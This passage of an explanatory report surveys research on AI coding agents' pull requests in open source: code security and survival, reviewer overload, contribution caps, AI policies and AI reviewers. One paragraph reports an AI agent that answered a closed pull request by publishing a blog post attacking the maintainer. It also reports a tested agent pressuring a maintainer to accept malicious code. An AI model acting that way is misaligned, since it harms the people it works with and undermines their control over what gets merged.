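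Studies comparing the security of agents' and people's code have reached different conclusions. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Agents did better mainly because they wrote fewer credentials into the code. Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5%, but its median pull request in this sample changed 495 lines, several times as many as any other group's, so it had more places for a pattern to appear. The differences between agents and people were negligible per line.

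In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) found the opposite in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for security weaknesses, on the files in each commit before and after the change. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many findings per changed line as people's commits did, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Agents' commits also introduced slightly more known vulnerabilities through the outside libraries they added.

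Xia and Miller's study is the better evidence because Semgrep's rules are more thorough than a short list of patterns, and because it compared agents with people while allowing for differences between repositories. Neither study checked whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. The results may also differ because Xia and Miller's data cover a later period, when agents may have been doing more demanding work.

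### Three days against 34

Pham and Ghaleb found that more than nine in ten of the functions and classes added by agents and by people were still there in both groups. Somebody had removed 7.33% of the 7,338 that agents added and 4.10% of the 8,089 that people added. Those removed had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent added them and 34 days if a person did.

Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly. That doesn't fit well with the line-by-line data in *Will It Survive?*, where lines in test files lasted longer than other lines.

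A more likely explanation is that the records for agents cover less time. Codex made most of the agent pull requests in the sample, and its first ones date from mid-May 2025, about 75 days before the data end. Suppose half of all short-lived functions last 3 days and half last 100, whether an agent or a person wrote them. The records for people, which start in January, would include both kinds of removal, but the records for Codex would include only the early ones, so its median would be 3 days even though the code was no different.

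AIDev's uneven coverage probably matters here too. Pham and Ghaleb appear to have seen only removals made by pull requests in the dataset. If a person adds a function and a colleague deletes it in a pull request outside the dataset, the function seems to survive. Pham and Ghaleb also found later changes to only 3.36% of the new files that people added, which is suspiciously low. *Will It Survive?*, which used each project's full history, found later changes to 88% of the files that people's pull requests had touched.

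Changes made soon after a merge can also be planned. Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab read 20 of these commits and found that 14 continued the original task or a series of similar ones. For example, an agent that replaces `page_count` in three steps would add a temporary function on Monday and delete it on Wednesday, and Pham and Ghaleb would count that function as short-lived code.

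### How long the lines last

Studies that follow every added line, including those that nobody has changed yet, avoid the problem with the medians, but they still need a definition of when a line has ended. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) covers 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects, without separating agents from people. The median line lasted 1.3 years if moving or rewording it counted as its end, and 3.0 years if it didn't. About a quarter of the lines disappeared with their file or in a large deletion, which usually results from a decision about a whole feature.

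The concern that AI-written code is disposable comes partly from GitClear, a vendor of code-measurement tools. It reported that the share of lines changed within two weeks rose between 2020 and 2023, as AI assistants spread. Its count predates the five agents in AIDev.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. By then, somebody had changed or deleted 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. Overall, agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate than people's lines in the same repository, but there was no difference in the first two weeks after the merge.

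This advantage came from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as people's. It also depended on giving each pull request equal weight. When each line had equal weight instead, a few huge pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer significant. The Copilot and Codex pull requests were also merged later in the year than people's on average. The advantage nearly vanished in a comparison of code merged in the same repository and month, though few repositories had enough agent and human code to make that test precise.

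*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by the same researchers, varied nine such choices across 88 analyses. The result for Devin depended on how the researchers treated lines from the same project. A commit that reformats a file can change 500 lines at once, but those changes reflect a single decision. Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when the researchers ignored this, but in only three when they allowed for it, which is about what chance would produce.

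### Why people change it

Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how soon lines of code written by agents and by people changed, but agents' lines were 49% more likely to change because of a bug fix or other correction, with a 95% interval of 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found no such difference. About 24% of the modifications to both agents' and people's code corrected a defect. They used language models to classify the commits and adjusted for the models' mistakes. Keyword rules did much worse, partly because developers often begin a commit message with "fix:" when they are only tidying up. One commit that the rules counted as a correction had only changed the style of 128 lines written by Devin.

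Xia and Miller also relied mainly on keywords and prefixes, and used a model for the unclear cases. Their labels agreed almost completely with a person's on 100 commits, so bad labels may not explain their result. Together with the count of follow-up fixes, their result suggests that agents' code needs somewhat more repair. The excess in both studies was between one and two per hundred, measured in pull requests over a month in one and in lines over six months in the other.

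### Does review make a difference?

If review caught agents' mistakes, code that got more review should need fewer fixes later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found some sign of this when they pooled all projects. Agent pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received fewer comments and reviews.

Within a single repository, the pattern reversed. Among agent pull requests that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many comments and reviews had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Difficult changes probably lead to both more discussion and more bugs. The overall pattern may come largely from Codex, whose pull requests rarely get comments and had the highest rate of fixes.

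Xia and Miller compared whole projects and found that agents' lines changed sooner, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each 10-point rise in the share of unreviewed merges was associated with a rise of about 6% in the rate at which agents' lines changed relative to people's. The lower end of the 95% interval is barely above no effect, and the six project characteristics they tested together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

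That rate also counts every change to a line, not just repairs. A small team that rewrites its product every month may skip reviews and replace agents' code quickly, without either habit causing the other. The unreviewed share includes people's pull requests too, so it shows how a project works in general, not whether anyone read the agent's code.

None of these studies can separate the effect of review from the choice of what to review. Projects skip review far more often for agents' test changes than for agents' bug fixes, and lines in tests last longer anyway. Unreviewed code could therefore look more durable even if review always improves the code.

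To test whether independent review reduces later fixes, an experiment could randomly assign independent reviewers to some agent pull requests and compare how often each group needs a fix. If 4% of pull requests normally need one, an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 3% would require more than 5,000 pull requests in each group, so the experiment would have to span many projects.

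## How do projects and platforms limit the load on reviewers?

Projects limit the load on reviewers mainly by restricting who can submit pull requests and how many, and by having AI tools read the changes first. Caps and bans let maintainers set aside pull requests without reading them, but they also turn away newcomers with good changes. Projects where AI agents review pull requests tend to decide on them faster, though nobody has shown that the reviews are better. Much of the evidence comes from maintainers of busy open-source projects describing their own work.

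### Cheaper to make than to review

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data. He used to give newcomers' pull requests priority because the project needed more people to write code and he saw helping them learn as an investment in the community. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (October 2026), he explains why he stopped. One sentence typed into a coding agent can now produce more code than a reviewer can handle, and the person who typed it may not have read the result.

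*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, from December, reports that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts each month that opened their first pull request more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. If those were as long as the median agent pull request in AIDev, about 90 changed lines, a maintainer reading 400 lines an hour would have needed about 2.7 hours to read them.

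Lamb used to feel that he owed every author a review, because opening a pull request took effort and so showed commitment to the project. Now his comments often get replies that arrive within minutes and look like unedited AI output. He can run an agent himself, so he gains nothing by instructing one through a stranger.

This is one maintainer's account. The number of open pull requests also rises when reviewers fall behind, and Lamb admits he tends to start too many things at once. He inferred from the volume that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts. He acknowledges that even without AI, people often write code that solves the wrong problem.

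The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, heard similar complaints in a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, published in October 2026. Respondents estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was "AI slop". Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, describes these as low-quality, AI-generated submissions. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes them as "low quality or AI-generated", which would also include a good fix written by an agent.

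In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%, and 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」* reports that 59% of all maintainers, and 69% of those in large projects, had seen more contributions since generative AI took off.

All of these figures are self-reported, and the 64% may represent only a few dozen people because only some of the 234 respondents maintain large projects. Among contributors, 61% said they review AI-generated code in detail and test it thoroughly before submitting it. Maintainers and contributors could both be right if careless contributors don't answer surveys. The public records from mid-2025 suggest a much lighter load on the typical project, but they are a year older than the survey and include many projects with little activity.

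### Caps on open pull requests

In February 2026, GitHub gave projects two new settings. One turns pull requests off, and the other accepts them only from collaborators, people the project has already given access. In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou, a longtime open-source maintainer, agrees with GitHub that review has become the scarce resource, but objects that the switch stops everybody, including the people a project would like to hear from.

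GitHub (2026) added a milder control in June. A project can limit how many pull requests each person without write access may have open at once. A contributor who reaches the limit has to close or merge one before opening another. Pull requests that an agent opens for someone count toward that person's limit, but drafts don't. A project can exempt trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list. Since August, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), an organization can also apply one limit to all its repositories.

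Limiting how many pull requests a contributor can have open is meant to make them choose their best. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the limit made his team want to review pull requests again, and Mike McQuaid of Homebrew says it keeps outside contributions at a level the project can handle. GitHub chose these quotations and did not publish any figures on the effect.

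DataFusion's experience suggests that the effect has limits. The project allows each outsider three open pull requests, not counting drafts, yet Lamb reported in December that the total was still climbing. The cap doesn't limit the number of accounts, so 100 newcomers can still have 300 pull requests open. GitHub also concedes that a cap in one project doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of others. Lamb saw several accounts submit to more than 20 repositories in 30 days.

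The cap also restricts careful contributors. The three-step stack that replaces the shop's `page_count` would use the whole allowance at DataFusion, unless the author left part of it in draft. Lamb says he often takes weeks to review a pull request, and an outsider with three waiting can't submit a fourth for review, however good it is.

A bypass list lets regular contributors exceed the cap on open pull requests, but it also creates a small risk. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026), an email to the governing committee of the mapping software GRASS, Choinière explains that the list was still empty because, with nobody exempt, the cap would protect the project if somebody hijacked a close collaborator's account.

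DataFusion also ran short of computing time. On some days in the fall, CI jobs waited more than seven hours to start. The project now runs outside contributors' tests in the contributors' own copies of the repository, using their GitHub allowance, and the wait on its own repository has fallen back to minutes. This moves part of the computing load to the people who create it, without requiring anyone to judge their code.

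### Disclosure rules and bans

Other projects regulate the use of AI itself. The Linux kernel asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by:" line that names the tool and model. Ghostty, a terminal program, allows AI but permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code. According to Danjou, it also puts their names on a public list that other projects can use. Codeberg, a site for hosting open-source code, has changed its terms to ban code generated by language models.

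In the Linux Foundation's survey, 35% of projects had a policy that permitted AI-assisted contributions, 10% banned them and 23% planned a policy. The remaining 32% neither had a policy nor planned one. RedMonk, an analyst firm, keeps a comparison of such policies that began with 32 organizations and has grown to 86.

A disclosure rule takes almost no effort to write and can help reviewers know what to look for. But it depends on honesty, and about one in five contributors in the survey said they never mention AI. Non-disclosure was far more common among pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that 13.9% of the pull request authors disclosed their use of AI at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

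A ban is harder to enforce, because agents' marks are optional in several products and the code contains little evidence of whether an agent wrote it. A contributor who admits to using Claude Code on the paging fix would have the pull request rejected, while one who deletes the co-author line might get the same five lines merged. Maintainers have to guess which code came from an agent, and they may wrongly accuse people who wrote their own.

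DataFusion instead regulates supervision, with a policy that permits AI but asks agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. Maintainers quickly close pull requests that seem to lack it. This rule is closer to Lamb's concern, but maintainers still have to infer oversight from the behavior of the pull request's author.

### What maintainers flag as slop

Raskin and colleagues studied how maintainers apply such judgments. They searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. Almost none of these were opened before the fall of 2025, but 62 were opened in January 2026 and more than 320 a month from May to July.

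Projects merged only 11 of the labeled pull requests and closed 97.9% without merging them. Half of those closures came within about six hours. These figures don't measure the quality of AI-written pull requests in general, because maintainers probably often add the label after deciding to close a pull request.

The flagged pull requests were mostly small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files, so a size limit would not have stopped them. A rule that every pull request must link to an issue would not have helped much either, since two-thirds of them already did. Raskin and colleagues also read the comments on each pull request to find out why the maintainers had flagged or closed it. These were the most common reasons, along with one that is easy to check:

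| Reason given by maintainers | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The change makes no sense | 122 |
| Looks AI-generated | 117 |
| Adds nothing of value | 92 |
| Ignores the contribution guidelines | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicates another open pull request | 76 |
| No sufficient sign of testing | 67 |
| Does not fix the problem | 64 |
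| Fails to build | 42 |

The researchers write that most of the pull requests were closed without a reason, but only 439 were, about a quarter of the total. They suspect that tired maintainers stop explaining themselves, though some may have a policy of not replying. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied 42% of the sample and 339 of the 439 closures without a reason, so the finding mostly reflects their habits.

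Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests. That is a lower bound, since many projects close unwanted work without labelling it, and "slop" only recently became a common word. Maintainers may also have applied the label to clumsy work by beginners who used no AI. Only 4.1% of the contributors protested, which the researchers find somewhat reassuring, but a newcomer who gets a "slop" label within hours may leave without protesting.

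### Judging the sender

Some filters are based on the contributor's account rather than the code. Lamb now gives priority to pull requests that another contributor has approved, and to those from people who use the software, past contributors, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with some history. Transformers has a bot that flags pull requests from new accounts and from accounts that have copied an unusually large number of repositories within a day. Since April, GitHub (2026) has shown contributors' roles in public lists of pull requests, so maintainers can sort contributors before reading their pull requests.

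*Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article labeled as AI-generated by its publisher, Pipeline Mag, argues that filtering pull requests by sender puts newcomers at a disadvantage. It cites an October 28 change by GitHub that lets projects exempt people from the cap if their accounts are old enough or if they have had enough pull requests merged in the project. The article proposes filtering for reasons that anyone can check in the pull request, such as a failed build or a duplicate. It also acknowledges that the age rule is only an exemption from a cap, and that nobody has compared filtering by sender with filtering by code.

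Maintainers filter by sender because it takes seconds, while someone has to read a change to see that it adds nothing. Checking for failed builds, duplicates and missing tests would not replace that reading, because together they account for 185 of the reasons in the table, fewer than the judgments that a change was senseless or worthless.

The objection is still strong. Suppose a customer who could not find the last product in the shop opens a GitHub account and submits the paging fix. Lamb would put this person first if he noticed that they use the software, but a filter on account age would put them last. Lamb recognizes that newcomers need a record before anyone will look at their work and can't build one until somebody does. He is confident that motivated people will find a way, but he gives no evidence. Some projects require an existing member to vouch for newcomers, which is harder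 for people who know nobody there.

An old account or a quick reply doesn't prove good faith either. Danjou describes an AI agent that submitted a patch to the plotting library matplotlib. A maintainer closed it because the project reserves some tasks for people. The agent then looked through the maintainer's past work and published a blog post calling him insecure and territorial. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent being tested had pressed a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and that he had refused.

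### Projects that use their own agents

Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing software tldraw, has closed the project to all outside pull requests. According to Danjou, Ruiz argues that if writing the code is the easy part, he has little reason to want someone else to write it. An outsider's five-line paging fix saves the shop's owner almost no work when the owner's agent can write the same five lines. The customer's report that a product is missing is still valuable, because no agent could have had that information.

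*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes a project that tries to keep this information. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. Astro, a web framework by the same creator, has agents reproduce a reported bug and suggest a fix, then asks the person who reported it to confirm that the fix works before a maintainer looks at it. In the shop, the customer would check that the last product now appears.

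Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June. The company set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them, and a person merges the results. Four weeks later, Vercel said, these agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues. These are the company's own figures, and a closed issue may not have been fixed correctly. The approach still makes sense for reviewers. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, says the team learns to trust a particular agent setup after it has fixed many bugs of the same kind, which maintainers can't do with agents run by hundreds of strangers.

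The project has to pay for the agents, though, and small volunteer projects may not be able to afford them. AI companies have offered some help with the wider problem. According to heise online's *AI Slop vs. Open Source*, seven firms and their units, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, gave the Linux Foundation 12.5 million dollars for open source security work. A project that doesn't accept outside pull requests also loses one of the usual ways to gain new maintainers, who do the reviewing.

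### How AI reviewers work

Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use AI tools to help vet contributions, mostly to summarize a change or look for logic errors. A simple AI reviewer gives a language model the diff and posts the model's comments. An agent reviewer can also search the repository, run tools and check its findings before it comments. A model given only the diff would miss the problem with the paging fix, because the diff doesn't include the code for the New arrivals box. An agent could search for `page_count`, find the old `+ 1`, and warn that the box will be empty.

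The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can do the tedious searching that people skip, on every pull request, as soon as it opens. A person can then spend time deciding whether the shop should have a third page at all.

Qodo, a company that sells AI review, has made the much-quoted claim that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when an AI review tool is on. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) tested whether bots can review pull requests without people. They used agent pull requests from AIDev with comments on particular lines. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only bots had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The merge rate for pull requests with comments from both was in between.

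The gap doesn't show that the bots reviewed badly. Perhaps no person commented on the bot-only pull requests because no one was interested in them. Also, 20% of them were still open, twice the share of pull requests that only people had commented on. Some bots in the sample are security scanners, which look for specific flaws and don't judge whether a change is worth having.

Chowdhury and colleagues then examined the 98 bot-only pull requests that projects had closed. In 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments were about serious matters such as crashes, security or design. They conclude that noisy comments are a substantial cause of closures. But they did not do the same count for merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise. Their method also starts from keywords, so a comment pointing out that the New arrivals code still adds one might count as noise.

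Noise from bots adds to the load because someone still has to read the comments that authors don't act on. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a large analysis in which authors acted on 60% of people's comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of bots' comments.

### Faster decisions on a million pull requests

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It compares each project across three periods: before any generative AI reviewer, after the first language-model reviewer, and after the first agent reviewer. It also groups the projects by how they adopted these tools.

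In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 days per thousand changed lines before AI review to about 6 in the agent period. In projects that took up agents quickly after making little use of earlier tools, it fell from 10.4 to about 6. The 22% of projects that had relied heavily on language-model reviewers from the start got no faster.

Part of the gain may come from measuring review time per line of code. If a 100-line change and a 200-line change each wait a day, the first takes ten days per thousand lines and the second takes five. The researchers found that in the groups that sped up, agents were more often involved in large changes, so those groups' reviews could look faster even if decisions came no sooner.

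The reviews did not improve by the study's measure, which counts "review smells", signs of a possibly poor review. At least one smell appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone and in 78% to 94% of those that involved AI. Most of the difference comes from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A bot that reviews everything will always meet that definition, even if it does good work. The smells don't measure how many defects a reviewer missed, so the study can't show whether AI review catches more or fewer.

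Its description of how people behave is more worrying. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases. They posted a summary, and a person answered with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The person decided quickly because they relied on the agent's account of a bug they had not seen.

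The study cites one earlier experiment that found AI assistance may make reviews take longer, but another that found it reduces the reviewer's mental load and improves understanding.

### When author and reviewer share blind spots

An AI reviewer is least useful if it tends to miss the mistakes made by the model that wrote the code. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that review agents often check code written by an agent from the same company, as when Copilot reviews its own pull requests.

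If an agent caught 60% of its own mistakes before submitting a change, 40% would remain. A reviewer that independently caught 60% of those would leave 16% of the original mistakes in the code. A reviewer with exactly the same blind spots as the agent would catch none of them and leave the full 40%, though the pull requests would look equally well reviewed.

These studies didn't measure how much the blind spots overlap. In the Bun port, Claude agents caught serious errors in other Claude agents' code, so the overlap is not complete, but 19 regressions got past both the agents and the tests. Another company's model might catch more, but some mistakes come from missing information that a different model won't have either. If the issue leaves out that the shop's owner wanted a longer second page, any model that reads it may approve a third page.

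Lamb warns that maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests only because a coding agent did. He now rereads approved changes before they are merged and asks for revisions much more often. After he insisted that one author explain the code comments in their own words, the pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and the new behavior became much easier to see.

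He also describes a series of patches by different authors to the way DataFusion plans subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch handled one new case but introduced several bugs that gave wrong results. The project stopped taking them and is working on a design that covers the general case. A reviewer, human or AI, who saw one patch at a time could easily have approved them all.
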